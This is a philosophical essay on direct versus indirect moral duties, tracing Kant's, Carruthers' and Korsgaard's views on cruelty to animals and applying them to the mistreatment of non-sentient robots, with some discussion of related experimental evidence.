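# Direct and Indirect Duties: From Kant on Animals to Cruelty Toward Robots

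## Duties to a being and duties concerning it

A direct duty is a duty that a person owes to a being, so that breaking it wrongs that being. An indirect duty also concerns a being, but the person owes it to someone else or to himself. Philosophers use the distinction mostly in the ethics of animals. Almost everyone agrees that torturing a dog for fun is wrong, but philosophers disagree about whom it wrongs. Many say it wrongs the dog. Immanuel Kant, writing in the eighteenth century, held that people have no duties to dogs, only duties to human beings that also limit what they may do to dogs. The contemporary philosopher Peter Carruthers reaches a similar conclusion from a theory of morality as a contract. More recently, the robotics researcher Kate Darling and a number of ethicists have applied the same reasoning to machines. They argue that even if a robot feels nothing, people may have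 good reason not to mistreat it, perhaps good enough to justify a law.

Indirect duties concerning objects are common. Sebo (2005), in *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Moral Duties to Animals*, gives the examples of burning down houses, smudging paintings with one's fingertips and ripping the heads off teddy bears. These acts are wrong because other people value the objects, and those people are the ones wronged. The duties depend on people continuing to value the objects, so if everybody stopped caring about the teddy bear, it would be permissible to rip its head off.

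The difference is easy to miss with animals because an indirect duty about dogs and a direct duty to dogs can both forbid kicking a dog. Camenzind (2021), in *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn*, separates the object of a duty, the thing it is about, from the being who holds the claim. The dog is the object on either view, and the dispute is over who holds the claim.

A being to which people can owe direct duties has moral status, which Carruthers calls moral standing. In *Moral Status*, DeGrazia and Millum (2021) give two conditions for it: moral agents have obligations regarding how they treat the being, and they have those obligations for that being's sake. Paintings lack moral status because people's obligations regarding them are not for the paintings' sake. Under an indirect theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a society could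 have excellent reasons to treat a being as though it had moral status, because other beings would suffer otherwise, but the being would still lack that status. The entry also notes that talk of owing and wronging belongs mainly to non-utilitarian ethics. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total welfare they produce, can count a dog's pain for the dog's own sake without saying that anyone owes the dog anything.

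Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. DeGrazia and Millum hold that all and only sentient beings have moral status, since only a being with feelings has a stake in how things go. Cholbi (2014) explains in *A Direct Kantian Duty to Animals* that Kant accepted that animals feel pain but denied them moral status, because he thought moral status required a rational will. Whether something can suffer is therefore a separate question from whether anyone owes it anything.

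### A dog and a robot dog

Suppose a man kicks a dog, and later kicks a robot dog. Boston Dynamics released a video of a real case like the second in February 2015. In it, a man kicks the company's four-legged robot Spot hard in the side to show how well it keeps its balance. Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, reports that the video had some 20 million views and that many commenters felt sorry for the robot or called the kick cruel.

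Sparrow then asks readers to imagine a robot that looks much more like a dog, and that flinches, cowers and cries out. A man beats it with growing rage and finally "kills" it with a baseball bat. This imagined machine is a social robot, meaning one built to interact with people through humanlike or animal-like appearance or behaviour. Such designs draw on anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities to things that are not human. *Social Robots and Society* reports that researchers disagree over whether giving in to that tendency is a mistake that leads to deception or can be useful and fitting. Suppose the robot dog flinches like the one Sparrow describes but has no sentience, so that nothing hurts it.

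Either kick might be wrong for any of five reasons, and under each one the man wrongs a different person or creature.

| Ground | Whom the man wrongs | Real dog | Robot dog | If he is alone and owns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain of the thing he kicks | The dog | Applies | Does not apply | Remains for the real dog |
| Damage to property | The owner | Applies | Applies | Disappears |
| Distress to onlookers | The onlookers | Applies | Applies | Disappears |
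| Risk to people he may later hurt | Those people | Applies if kicking hardens him | Applies if kicking hardens him | Remains, on the same condition |
| Damage to his own character | Himself | Applies, on Kant's view | Open to dispute | Remains, if it applied at all |

Only the top row describes a direct duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* treats property and distress as the straightforward indirect cases, since someone who hurts your pet harms you, and someone who hurts an animal in public for fun upsets people he has a duty not to upset. Distress is a weaker basis for a duty than it looks, though. Sparrow, discussing a different robot, remarks that if an act were not wrong to begin with, it would be unclear why it should be so upsetting. People wince at the robot kick because they think the man is being cruel, so their wincing can hardly be what makes the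 kick cruel.

Neither ground applies if the man owns what he kicks and nobody ever finds out. Philosophers use such cases as a test because most people still think kicking the real dog is wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who tortures his own cat in secret. DeGrazia and Millum describe a person who beats an unowned bird to death where no one will learn of it, and they conclude that only the victim's moral status can adequately explain the wrong. Their example does not establish that conclusion. It rules out property and other people's distress as explanations, but the act could still be wrong because it makes the attacker more likely to mistreat people.

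Take those other people. The man may never hurt any of them, so the wrong cannot consist in the harm itself; it has to lie in raising the risk. Flattery (2023), in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, sets out the argument accordingly:

1. People who regularly mistreat sentient-like robots become more likely to mistreat humans.
2. People should steer clear of whatever raises their chances of mistreating humans.
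3. Therefore people should not mistreat sentient-like robots.

Flattery finds the same argument in Kant, with "animals" in place of "sentient-like robots". The argument is about what someone does regularly. A single kick may be too little to change the man, in which case the argument gives him no reason to refrain from it.

Kant's published view, as Camenzind reads it, forbids torturing an animal even if nobody else owns it and no third party suffers, because people have a duty to themselves to preserve their capacity for fellow-feeling. Camenzind infers that the common objection that indirect views rely on doubtful psychology applies only to Kant's lectures. That seems too generous. The duty to oneself does not depend on whether cruelty to animals leads to later harm to others, but it still depends on whether kicking a dog dulls the kicker's fellow-feeling, which is also a psychological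 question.

Cholbi objects for a different reason. This account makes the man the wronged party when he kicks a dog, but in Cholbi's view he misuses his moral agency because he wrongs the dog, and indirect duties cannot explain that. The objection does not apply to the robot dog, because the robot cannot be wronged. If the man owns the robot and is alone with it, he can wrong only himself and the people he may later hurt.

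### Cause, sign and character

Arguments from those two grounds tend to conflate three claims. The brutalization claim is that cruelty to a non-human makes a person more likely to treat humans badly. The diagnostic claim is that such cruelty is a sign of a disposition that also endangers humans, whether or not it causes that disposition. The expressive claim is that an act can be wrong because of the bad character it displays, even if no harm follows.

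Writers on the subject move easily between the expressive claim, that mistreatment shows bad character, and the causal claim, that it helps produce bad character. Cholbi includes both when he summarises Kant as opposing mistreatment because it "exemplifies, or encourages the development of, bad moral character". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Kant's remark that we can judge a man's heart by how he treats animals, and Carruthers's that torturing a cat betrays an indifference to suffering which may come out in dealings with people. Both remarks treat cruelty as a sign of character. The entry then restates the position as a causal one, a worry that cruelty to animals will make us crueller to humans.

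If the brutalization claim is true, taking the robot dog away from the man makes his family safer. If only the diagnostic claim is true, taking it away doesn't change him, and his family loses a warning sign. The brutalization claim is not obviously true. The philosopher Robert Nozick, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, asked why killing animals should brutalize someone who keeps the line between animals and persons clearly in mind.

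The expressive claim does not depend on what happens to the family. Sparrow turns to it partly because researchers have argued for decades, without agreeing, over whether violent representations cause violence. In his view, only a cruel person would take pleasure in "torturing" a robot, and that is enough to criticise the act. He also imagines a man with two robot butlers, one white and one black, who speaks politely to the white one but swears at and beats the black one. Many people would call this racist without knowing how he treats his neighbours.

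Judgment in these cases depends on motive, so a kick alone does not show that someone acted wrongly. An engineer who kicks the robot dog Spot to test its balance need not enjoy it or mean anything by it. It is also less clear to whom a cruel person owes better conduct. A Kantian can answer that he owes it to himself. A virtue ethicist, who begins by asking what sort of person to be, need not say that it is owed to anyone.

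### Evidence for each claim

Testing whether kicking robots brutalizes people requires an experiment with random assignment. Comparing people who already kick robot dogs with people who don't isn't enough, because the kickers may have been rougher to begin with. A researcher could instead toss a coin for each of, say, 200 volunteers to decide whether they kick a robot dog or walk it, and then watch how they all treat a stranger. Because the coin toss doesn't depend on temper or upbringing, the two groups will start out much alike if there are enough volunteers. If their treatment of the stranger then differs by more than chance would explain, the difference comes from what they did with the robot.

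Researchers often report the size of such a difference as d, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread of individual scores). If the kickers average 5.5 on a rudeness scale, the walkers average 5.0 and the standard deviation is 1, then d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve and d is 0.5, the average kicker scores higher than about 69 per cent of the walkers, so the two groups still overlap considerably. As of 2023, Flattery knew of no study showing a causal link between treating robots badly and treating humans badly. It would be unethical to run the kicking experiment with real dogs, which is one reason research on animal cruelty relies so heavily on correlations.

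A correlation measures how closely two things go together, on a scale from −1 (one rises exactly as the other falls) through 0 (no such pattern) to 1 (they rise in step). This is the right kind of evidence for the diagnostic claim. If people who mistreat robot dogs also tend to hit people, kicking a robot dog is a warning sign whatever the reason for the link; a violent childhood might have produced both habits. Even careful writers can be tempted to infer a cause from a correlation. Cholbi says in a footnote that later research has vindicated Kant's view that mistreating animals hardens people, and cites findings that cruelty to animals, especially by children and adolescents, predicts later violence. Those findings support the diagnostic claim but leave open whether the cruelty helps cause the violence, as the brutalization claim holds.

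The expressive claim needs mainly moral argument, because the number of people who find an act vicious doesn't settle whether it is. Experiments can still test the factual claims made alongside it. Sparrow condemns cruelty to robots but has no inclination to praise kindness to them. He suspected, based on conference and seminar audiences, that many people share this asymmetry, but he had not run a formal experiment.

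Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026) report a preregistered experiment in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*. They recorded their plan in advance, which makes it harder for researchers to try one analysis after another until they get a result they like. They analysed answers from 146 adults in the United States. Each participant was randomly assigned one of ten levels of conduct, from very bad to very good, and read four short stories at that level about a person dealing with a robot. Participants then rated the person's virtues and how permissible the act was.

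Conduct made a large difference to virtue ratings. People in the worst stories mostly scored between 2 and 4 out of 10, and people in the best stories scored around 8. The study assigned participants to stories at random, so the stories must have produced that gap. The study also found a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70 between how permissible participants found an act and how virtuous they found the person. Neither of these ratings was randomly assigned, so participants may have judged the person by the act, or the act by the person.

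Wang and colleagues found no support for the asymmetry, since participants praised kindness about as much as they condemned cruelty. The best-fitting curve was a cubic, which they class as symmetrical. A curve with a single bend, roughly the shape that the asymmetry would give, explained at most half a percentage point more of the variation than a straight line did. The study's weak point is its permissibility scale, whose three questions were poorly correlated. The scale's reliability was 0.29, and researchers usually want at least 0.7, so Wang and colleagues could have missed a slight bend.

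Sparrow could accept the result and keep his view. He holds that people should not see virtue in kindness to a robot, so if most people do, he can reply that they are mistaken.

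## Kant's argument that cruelty to animals hardens people

Kant wrote little about animals, and what he wrote rests on his division of everything that exists into persons and things. He made this division in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), a short book setting out his basic moral theory. Persons are rational beings, who can act on principles. Kant held that this makes them ends in themselves, with a worth that doesn't depend on what anybody wants from them. Everything else has only relative worth, as a means to what persons want. The best-known version of his moral law applies this division by requiring us to treat humanity, in ourselves or in anyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" he meant the capacity to set goals by reason, so the rule would cover a rational alien, as Sebo points out, but not a dog.

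Kant called animals things, but he did not think they were machines. Baranzke (2004), in *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant*, shows that he rejected Descartes' view of animals as automata and credited them with sensation and choice. Wilson (2023), in *Kant, anthropocentrism, and animal welfare*, adds that in Kant's legal vocabulary a "thing" is anything that cannot be held responsible, and that the label does not permit cruelty. Still, Kant wrote that irrational animals are things "with which one can do as one likes". Wilson takes this to mean that people may use animals for human purposes. Even on that mild interpretation, Kant needed to explain why there should be any limits on their use.

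### The old dog and Hogarth's engravings

Kant made this argument in his lectures on ethics, where he worked through a textbook by Alexander Baumgarten that had a heading for duties to animals and spirits. The *Lectures on Ethics* we read today are students' notes, and Camenzind warns that Kant never authorised them and was sceptical of such notes. According to Kant in the Classroom, a website on Kant's teaching, more than a dozen of the known manuscripts go back to one common set of notes. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the first student recorded Kant's words accurately.

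Kant's main example is a dog that has served its master long and faithfully. The dog deserves a reward, by analogy with human service, and the master ought to keep it until it dies. If he shoots it because it can no longer work, he violates no duty to the dog, because the dog "cannot judge". But he damages the humane feelings he ought to show toward mankind. Kant says a man who is cruel to animals "becomes hard" in his dealings with people too.

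When the master in Kant's example shoots his dog, he stifles his gratitude for its faithful service. He need not be getting used to suffering, because a good shot kills the dog at once. Kant's general principle in the lectures is broad enough to cover this case. It holds that where animals behave in ways that resemble human conduct, treating them well maintains the corresponding habits toward people, such as gratitude for faithful service and sympathy for pain.

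Kant illustrated cruelty with William Hogarth's *The Four Stages of Cruelty*, a set of engravings from 1751. DRZE's *Brutalisation Argument* recounts how they follow Tom Nero from tormenting animals to murder, and then to his execution and the crude dissection of his corpse. Kant described a child pinching an animal's tail, a grown man driving his cart over a child, and finally a murder, and he thought the series an impressive lesson for children. He also remarked that butchers and doctors in England did not sit on juries because the sight of death had hardened them. Tom Nero is fictional, so the engravings illustrate the brutalization claim but are not evidence for it. They fit the diagnostic claim equally well, since a boy who was already cruel might have become a murderer even if he had never hurt an animal.

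Kant's remark about juries raises a problem for his argument. The butchers and doctors he describes become hard by doing useful work that he never condemns, so hardening alone cannot make an act wrong. He also says that people who experiment on living animals act cruelly but are justified by their praiseworthy aim, whereas nothing justifies cruelty for sport. Yet a person who hurts a dog presumably hears the same cries whatever the purpose. Kant needs a further rule for when people may risk becoming hardened, and in the lectures he offers only the statement that animals are man's instruments.

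### The argument of the *Metaphysics of Morals*

Kant's only published discussion of cruelty to animals comes in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), on the pages that scholars cite as 6:442–443, after the volume and page of the standard German edition. If one adds the analogy between animals and people from the lectures, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person has duties only to beings whose will can bind him, and only rational beings have such a will.
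2. Animals are not rational, so nobody has duties to them.
3. Animals are nevertheless analogues of humanity. They feel pain and give loyal service, and people respond to them with some of the feelings they have for one another.
4. Cruelty to animals dulls a person's feeling for their suffering, and so weakens his natural disposition to sympathy.
5. That disposition is very useful to morality in his relations with other people.
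6. He therefore has a duty not to be cruel to animals, although he does not owe it to them.

Kant thinks a duty to someone is a constraint that comes from their will. Broadie and Pybus, in *Kant's Treatment of Animals* (1974), give the example of a borrowed book that the borrower has promised not to damage. The lender can hold him to the promise or release him from it, and the book can't do either, so the duty is to the lender even though it is about the book. Kant thinks the same is true of a dog, so we can have duties about it but not to it.

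Baranzke explains that, for Kant, people can have duties only to persons they can encounter in experience. This excludes animals, which are not persons, and God, whom people cannot encounter. Kant accordingly makes the same point about religion a page later, saying that what people take for a duty to God is really a duty to themselves.

Kant thought that someone who believes he owes something to his dog has made an error he called an "amphiboly". In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he had used the word for confusing objects of pure thought with objects as they appear to the senses. Here, the owner mistakes a duty regarding the dog for a duty to it. Camenzind suggests that this mistake is easy to make because animals resemble people in many ways.

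The resemblance also explains why Kant thought cruelty to a dog was worse than smashing a crystal. He objected to the wanton destruction of crystals and plants because it weakens people's disposition to love something without wanting to use it. But he called cruelty to animals "far more intimately opposed" to a person's duty to himself, because it dulls his sympathy.

Kant adds several practical rules to the argument. People may kill animals quickly and painlessly, and may make them work within their strength, but may not treat them violently or cruelly. They should abhor agonising experiments done for mere speculation when they could reach the same end without them. They ought even to be grateful for the long service of an old horse or dog, as if it had been a member of the household.

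Camenzind compares Kant's rule on experiments with the "3Rs" of modern animal research, under which scientists should replace animals where they can, use fewer of them and hurt them less. Camenzind also thinks the demand for gratitude goes beyond any current welfare law. But once an experiment has a serious purpose and no gentler method exists, Kant does not ask whether the benefit is large enough to justify the pain, because in his view the animal's pain has no moral weight of its own.

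Some Kantians think the rules require more than Kant thought. According to Müller (2022), in *Korsgaard's Duties towards Animals*, Lara Denis argued in 2000 that the duty to cultivate sympathy implies a duty to be vegetarian, a conclusion Kant rejected. Denis also pointed out that Kant's concern extends to insects. In his lectures, Kant praised Leibniz for putting a tiny worm back on its leaf after examining it. Camenzind replies that Kant was admiring Leibniz and had no moral respect for the worm.

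### Danger to others or a duty to oneself

Kant says that sympathy is useful to morality. Its usefulness alone does not explain why a person must preserve it or to whom he owes the effort, and Kant's readers have offered two explanations.

Many take Kant to mean that cruelty is wrong because it makes the cruel person more likely to mistreat other people. Svoboda, in *A Reconsideration of Indirect Duties Regarding Non-Human Organisms*, calls this the orthodox interpretation. It fits the lectures, where Kant describes duties regarding animals as indirect duties toward humanity. Arthur Schopenhauer read the published text the same way and complained in 1840 that Kant wanted people to pity animals only for practice.

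Others hold that the cruel person violates a duty to himself. Baranzke argues this from the layout of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, where Kant put the ban on cruelty among the perfect duties to oneself. If he had forbidden cruelty for other people's benefit, he would have put the ban in the separate part on duties to others. A perfect duty requires or forbids particular acts, whereas an imperfect duty requires adopting a goal and leaves some freedom in how to pursue it. Svoboda agrees that the duty is to oneself but thinks it derives from an imperfect one, the duty to improve oneself morally, which rules out anything that erodes one's virtues. Denis's case for vegetarianism also starts from the duty to cultivate one's own sympathy.

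The brutalization claim has three steps: cruelty dulls a person's feeling for animal suffering, the dulling spreads to his feeling for human suffering, and as a result he treats people worse. All three must be true if cruelty is wrong because it endangers others. But if it is wrong because he owes it to himself to preserve his sympathy, the third step need not be true. He might lose much of his sympathy and still treat everyone correctly out of principle, yet he would have failed in his duty to preserve it.

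Kant believed that some people do their duty to others without sympathy. Svoboda cites Kant's "cold-hearted benefactor", who is indifferent to other people's suffering but helps them because it is his duty. If this man can do everything he owes to others, then losing one's sympathy breaks no duty to others, and on the orthodox interpretation Kant's ban on cruelty is only advice. That inference seems hasty, since most people think a drunk driver wrongs those he puts at risk even if he gets home without hitting anyone. Still, a defender of the orthodox interpretation needs the premise that people should avoid such risks. Flattery includes this premise in his version of the argument, but Kant does not state it in his remarks on animals.

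Baranzke, like Camenzind, thinks the duty to oneself avoids the objection that Kant's psychology is doubtful, and would remain even if cruelty to animals had no effect on how we treat people. Svoboda notes that Kant said in his lectures that tormenting animals is "demeaning to ourselves", which is close to the expressive claim. If cruelty demeans a person simply because of what it is, no experiment could prove Kant wrong. But the reason he gave in print is the psychological one. The paragraph's place in his book can show to whom he thought people owed the duty, but not why cruelty violates it.

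| Why cruelty to animals is wrong | To whom the person owes restraint | What has to be true | A cruel man who never becomes more dangerous to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| It endangers other people | Other people | Cruelty dulls sympathy for animals, the dulling spreads to people, and worse conduct follows | Does nothing wrong |
| It destroys sympathy that he ought to preserve | Himself | Cruelty dulls sympathy for animals, and the dulling spreads to people | Acts wrongly if he loses sympathy for people all the same |
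| It demeans him in itself | Himself | A moral claim about cruelty, with no psychology | Acts wrongly |

### Why cruelty to a thing should corrupt anyone

Broadie and Pybus think the argument fails whether the duty is to others or to oneself. They say Kant derives duties from reason alone, but whether cruelty makes people unsympathetic depends on facts about human beings that could have been different. They also think the duty fails to follow from Kant's usual test, which is whether everyone could act on the same principle without contradiction, because they see no contradiction in everyone treating animals as if they could not suffer. In their view, Kant's indirect duty is only a warning about a bad habit.

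A Kantian can reply that other duties in the *Metaphysics of Morals* rely on facts of this kind. Sebo reports that Kant condemned drunkenness because alcohol weakens people's capacity to use their powers, which is a fact about human bodies. Every rational being may have a duty not to damage its moral capacities, even though different things will damage them in different beings. But on this argument, a rational creature with no sympathy to lose would have no reason to spare a dog. That result is uncomfortable, but it does not make Kant's theory inconsistent.

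Broadie and Pybus's other objection starts from Kant's division between persons and things. For Kant, animals are things, and people should use things as means. If using animals as means leads people to use one another as means, then using any other thing should have the same effect, because Kant recognises no morally relevant difference between a dog and a hammer. People would then have to stop using tools. Broadie and Pybus call this absurd and note that it contradicts Kant's principle that whoever wills an end also wills the means.

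The objection misdescribes Kant's worry. Kant thinks that cruelty to animals corrupts people, not that merely using them does. He has no complaint about a farmer who uses a horse as a means but works it within its strength. Nobody can be cruel to a tool such as a hammer. Cholbi explains the difference by the capacity to suffer, which animals share with people but not with scraps of paper or lawn clippings. Broadie and Pybus deny that Kant can appeal to any such difference, because for him only rationality is morally relevant. But a feature of an object can affect what an act does to the person who performs it without giving the object a claim on that person. The sun's brightness, for example, makes staring at it harmful to the eyes but gives nobody a duty to the sun.

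Nozick's question about the person who never confuses animals with people is harder to answer, because it would arise even if everyone agreed that suffering makes the difference. Svoboda calls such a person a "principled anthropocentrist". He has trained himself to believe completely that harm to animals is morally irrelevant, and he tortures kittens for amusement. It is hard to see why this should make him a danger to people. He also understands Kant's division between persons and things rather well, which is awkward for Kant's argument. If understanding that division clearly protects people from brutalization, then the ban on cruelty is best justified for people who are confused about it.

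The most promising reply is that people react to suffering without first deciding whether the sufferer has moral status. A hurt dog yelps and shrinks away much as a hurt child does, and a man who tortures dogs for fun has to get used to those signs. His belief that dogs have no claim on him may help him get used to them, but it does not guarantee that he will still respond to similar signs in people. This reply is an empirical claim that depends on evidence about people such as slaughterhouse workers and animal abusers, and Kant had only some engravings and a remark about English juries. Carruthers, who defends much of Kant's conclusion, thinks that people's attitudes to animal suffering can be separate from their attitudes to human suffering.

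Svoboda replies by appealing to the duty to oneself, arguing that anyone who knowingly causes unnecessary harm erodes a virtue or develops a vice. Harm is unnecessary if its purpose is trivial or if a reasonable, gentler means would achieve it. The principled anthropocentrist who harms animals unnecessarily therefore damages his own benevolence, even if he is no danger to other people.

Whether the man has lost any benevolence depends on what benevolence covers. If it means concern for people, he may have lost none, and Svoboda has only asserted that he has. If it includes concern for animals, he clearly lacks that concern, but then a critic will ask why it is a virtue when nothing that happens to an animal matters in itself. Kant's published answer was that concern for animals helps people treat one another well, but it may make no difference to how this man treats people.

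### The wrong reason

Even if Kant is right about the psychology and cruelty to animals hardens everyone, many philosophers would still say he gives the wrong reason for avoiding it. Cholbi's complaint, that the cruel man misuses his moral agency because he wrongs the animal, would stand. Sebo argues that if animals matter only because people care about them, tearing the head off a kitten is no worse than tearing the head off a teddy bear. Sebo grants that Kant had a further objection to harming the kitten, that it might make people more violent, but this too is a reason about people. Peter Singer, whom Svoboda quotes, finds it "speciesist" to treat the effect on human beings as the real reason for kindness to animals, even if kindness to animals and kindness to humans often go together.

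One form of the complaint is that a Kantian spares the kitten selfishly, to preserve his own virtue. Svoboda replies that someone who tries to become benevolent without caring how animals fare will fail, just as someone who tries to be a good friend will fail if he ignores what his friend needs. The duty to oneself therefore requires sincere concern for the animal.

This is a good answer to the charge of selfishness. A Kantian can say that a sincerely concerned person who sees the kitten's pain as the reason to stop need not commit Kant's amphiboly, because caring about a being for its own sake is different from owing it something. Kant did think that people could love a crystal apart from any use for it. But on this account, the kitten still can't be the one who has been wronged. Critics who think the kitten is obviously the victim will not be satisfied, while Kantians who accept the argument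 about who can bind whom will deny that the kitten can be wronged.

Baranzke defends Kant by pointing out that Kant treats human bodies the same way he treats animals. Kant says that nobody can have a duty to a body, even a human one. Someone who feeds a hungry man has a duty with regard to the man's hunger, but the duty comes from the man's dignity as a moral being, not from the hunger itself. A dog's hunger doesn't create a duty by itself either, but in that case the only dignity involved is that of the person with the food. Baranzke concludes that Kant is not prejudiced in favour of humans.

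Sebo uses the same feature of Kant's theory to argue against Kant's conclusion about animals. If only rational nature matters directly, a surgeon who amputates a patient's arm against her will harms only her body, while a surgeon who anaesthetises her switches off her reason. People would then have a direct duty not to give anaesthetics but only an indirect duty not to cut off unwilling patients' arms. Sebo concludes that the animal side of human beings must also matter directly and that, for consistency, animals must too.

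A Kantian will say that a surgeon who amputates a patient's arm against her will wrongs her by overriding her refusal, which is an exercise of reason. This doesn't explain why she had good grounds to refuse. She wants to keep her arm because losing it would hurt and make her life worse, and losing a leg would do the same to a dog.

Kant's reason may also give animals only limited protection. Müller observes that a duty to cultivate sympathy and gratitude covers only the animals that people perceive. Wilson defends Kant with the example of a dairy farmer, who has reason to look after his cows both for his own moral perfection and because other people's happiness depends on them. Unlike the farmer, who sees his cows every day, a shopper who buys milk from a badly run farm may never see one, and so has little occasion to become hardened.

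Müller also doubts that the duty is very strong. If its purpose is to help people fulfil their duties to one another, it would be perverse to let it stop them from doing so. Svoboda thinks it is as strong as any other duty, because duties to oneself are no less important than duties to others. But even if that is true in general, this particular duty could still be weaker, and Kant's explanation of why sympathy matters supports Müller's view.

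### Korsgaard's duties to animals

Kant's argument about who can impose duties on whom may establish less than he thought. Camenzind compares animals with the "passive citizens" of Kant's political philosophy, such as women, children and house servants, who have no part in making the law. The law still protects them, and their exclusion does not imply that they exist for the use of those who vote. Similarly, animals' inability to impose duties does not show that they have value only as means.

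The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard develops this thought into a Kantian case for duties to animals in *Fellow Creatures* (2018), which Müller sets out in detail. Suppose a woman decides to go out for coffee. She treats her goal as a reason to leave the house, and also as a reason for other people not to block her way needlessly. She treats the goal as important because it is good for her and she takes herself to be important, not because she has any special insight that coffee is valuable in itself.

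Korsgaard then argues that the woman gives herself this importance simply as a creature for whom things can be good or bad. She cannot be doing it out of respect for her own rational choice, because until she has chosen there is no choice to respect. Things can be good or bad for dogs too, so consistent reasoning commits her to accepting that what is good or bad for a dog also gives everyone reasons, even if the dog cannot reason.

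A traditional Kantian can dispute the claim about capacity because the woman's power to choose exists before she makes any particular choice, so she could value her goals as those of a being with that power. Korsgaard's account still seems closer to how people think about their own pain. Someone with a toothache wants it to stop because it hurts, and would want that even if he were too feverish to set any goals.

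Wilson objects to Müller's related proposal that people should adopt animals' ends as their own. For Kant, an end is something a being chooses using a concept, and animals have no concepts, so they have instincts and inclinations but no ends for people to adopt. Wilson's objection does not apply to Korsgaard's argument, which requires only that things can go well or badly for the animal.

Korsgaard keeps Kant's view that one person can bind another only under a law that both share. She therefore distinguishes owing a duty to a being whose authority helped to make the law from owing it to a being that the law protects by giving it a claim. People owe duties to one another in both ways and to animals only in the second. She also distinguishes ends in themselves in an active sense, which can impose duties, from ends in themselves in a passive sense, whose good everyone must treat as important.

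Müller objects that this restates Kant's position. By a duty regarding animals, Kant meant one that protects them by governing what people do, without giving the animals any authority. Even Kant could say that a hissing cat "obligates" someone, meaning that its fear helps determine what he should do. But the authority behind the duty is entirely human, and on Korsgaard's account it comes from the agent's need to be consistent about her own value. Müller concludes that these are duties to oneself regarding animals.

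If so, they may also be weaker than Korsgaard wants. She holds that animals' claims matter as much as people's. Müller imagines someone who has started a vegetable garden and owes it to herself, for consistency, to tend it until the harvest. If another person needs help, she should obviously leave the vegetables. The comparison is not quite fair to Korsgaard, because abandoning a bean plant is bad only for the gardener, while ignoring a dog's pain leaves the dog in pain. But Müller is right that Korsgaard needs a further argument to show that the two kinds of duty are equally strong.

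If a duty is direct only when the being it is owed to can bind people by its own will, as Kant thought, Müller's criticism succeeds. Müller recommends that Kantians drop that requirement for duties in general. Cholbi instead argues for direct duties by treating animal welfare as good in its own right, independently of any rational will. People then have an imperfect duty to promote it, and may weigh one animal's welfare against another's in a way that Kantians would not accept between persons.

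If an animal has moral status whenever we have a duty that exists for its sake, as DeGrazia and Millum define the term, then Korsgaard has moved well beyond Kant. She holds that we should not torture a kitten because torture is bad for the kitten, whether or not cruelty dulls anyone's sympathy. On her account, Nozick's man who hurts only animals and stays gentle with people still acts wrongly whenever he hurts one.

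## Carruthers on why a moral contract leaves animals out

Peter Carruthers agrees with Kant that people owe animals nothing, but he argues from contractualism rather than from Kant's theory of the will. Contractualism holds that moral rules are those that rational agents would agree to, or could not reasonably reject. Carruthers set out the argument in his book *The Animals Issue* (1992) and revised it in an essay, *Against the moral standing of animals* (2012). The argument does not require him to deny that animals suffer. In a draft of the essay, also titled *The Animals Issue*, he assumes that most animals consciously feel pain and fear, and that some feel something like grief.

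Carruthers thinks animals lack rational agency. A rational agent can govern its behaviour by universal rules, such as "Don't tell lies", and can think about the good and bad effects of everyone following a rule. He believes that even chimpanzees can't do this. He would give full moral status to the members of any species that could, and to rational Martians.

### Rules by rational agents, for rational agents

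Contractualists ask what rules rational people would agree to under fair conditions, without supposing that anyone ever made such an agreement. Carruthers tries out two accounts of those conditions. In both, the people choosing the rules may not appeal to moral beliefs, because Carruthers wants the contract to explain where moral rules come from.

The American philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing rules from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about psychology and economics but not their own sex, strength, tastes or place in society, and each wants to do as well as possible. Since any of them might turn out to be weak or poor, they all have a selfish reason to choose rules that protect the weak and the poor. But they know that they are rational agents, so they have no selfish reason to protect creatures that are not.

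Rawls placed animals outside justice but thought that people owe them compassion and humanity, as *Artificial Persons* (2026) points out. Boonin-Vail, in *Contractarianism Gone Wild* (1994), quotes Rawls's admission that he did not claim the contract offered a way to approach questions about what people owe animals. Carruthers extends the contract from justice to the whole of morality, so leaving animals out of it matters much more in his theory.

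In T. M. Scanlon's version of the contract, real people look for rules that none of them could reasonably reject if they all wanted unforced agreement. There is no veil of ignorance, so they know who they are, and each has a kind of veto. This seems better for animals, because many real people love them and might veto rules that ignore them.

In *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of the book, Carruthers answers that caring deeply about something does not make a veto reasonable. Other people care just as deeply about how strangers dress, have sex or worship, and if everyone could veto rules on such grounds, no rules would be left. People can reasonably reject rules that ignore their own interests in general, or that let others interfere with their lives at will. Norcross (2000), in *Three Approaches to the Ethical Status of Animals*, replies that someone whose main project is protecting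 animals does suffer interference when others may treat animals as they like. Carruthers therefore needs a sharp line between stopping a person from acting and doing something that frustrates what the person cares about. Most defenders of individual liberty draw some such line, so needing one is not a serious problem for him.

Carruthers says the contractors would have no motive to appoint someone to speak for animals, as a court might appoint a lawyer for a pet in a dispute over a will, unless they already believed that animals deserved protection. He adds that the representatives would insist on equal rights, which is more than most people would accept, and that someone could then demand representatives for mountains and old buildings too.

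Tom Regan, a leading defender of animal rights, proposed that if the veil hides people's sex and talents, it could also hide their species. A contractor who might turn out to be a pig would not agree to factory farming. In the book, Carruthers objects that a contract on behalf of every species would leave contractualism unable to explain where morality comes from or why people care about it. On his account, human beings construct morality in order to live and cooperate with one another, and they care about it for the same reason.

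In the later essay, Carruthers argues instead that Rawls designed the veil to hide facts that people widely agree are morally irrelevant, such as race, and that most people do not think species is irrelevant. This reply is weaker because it relies on popular moral opinion to design the contract. Most people also think that a burning cat's pain is itself a reason to put out the fire, but Carruthers does not take that opinion into account.

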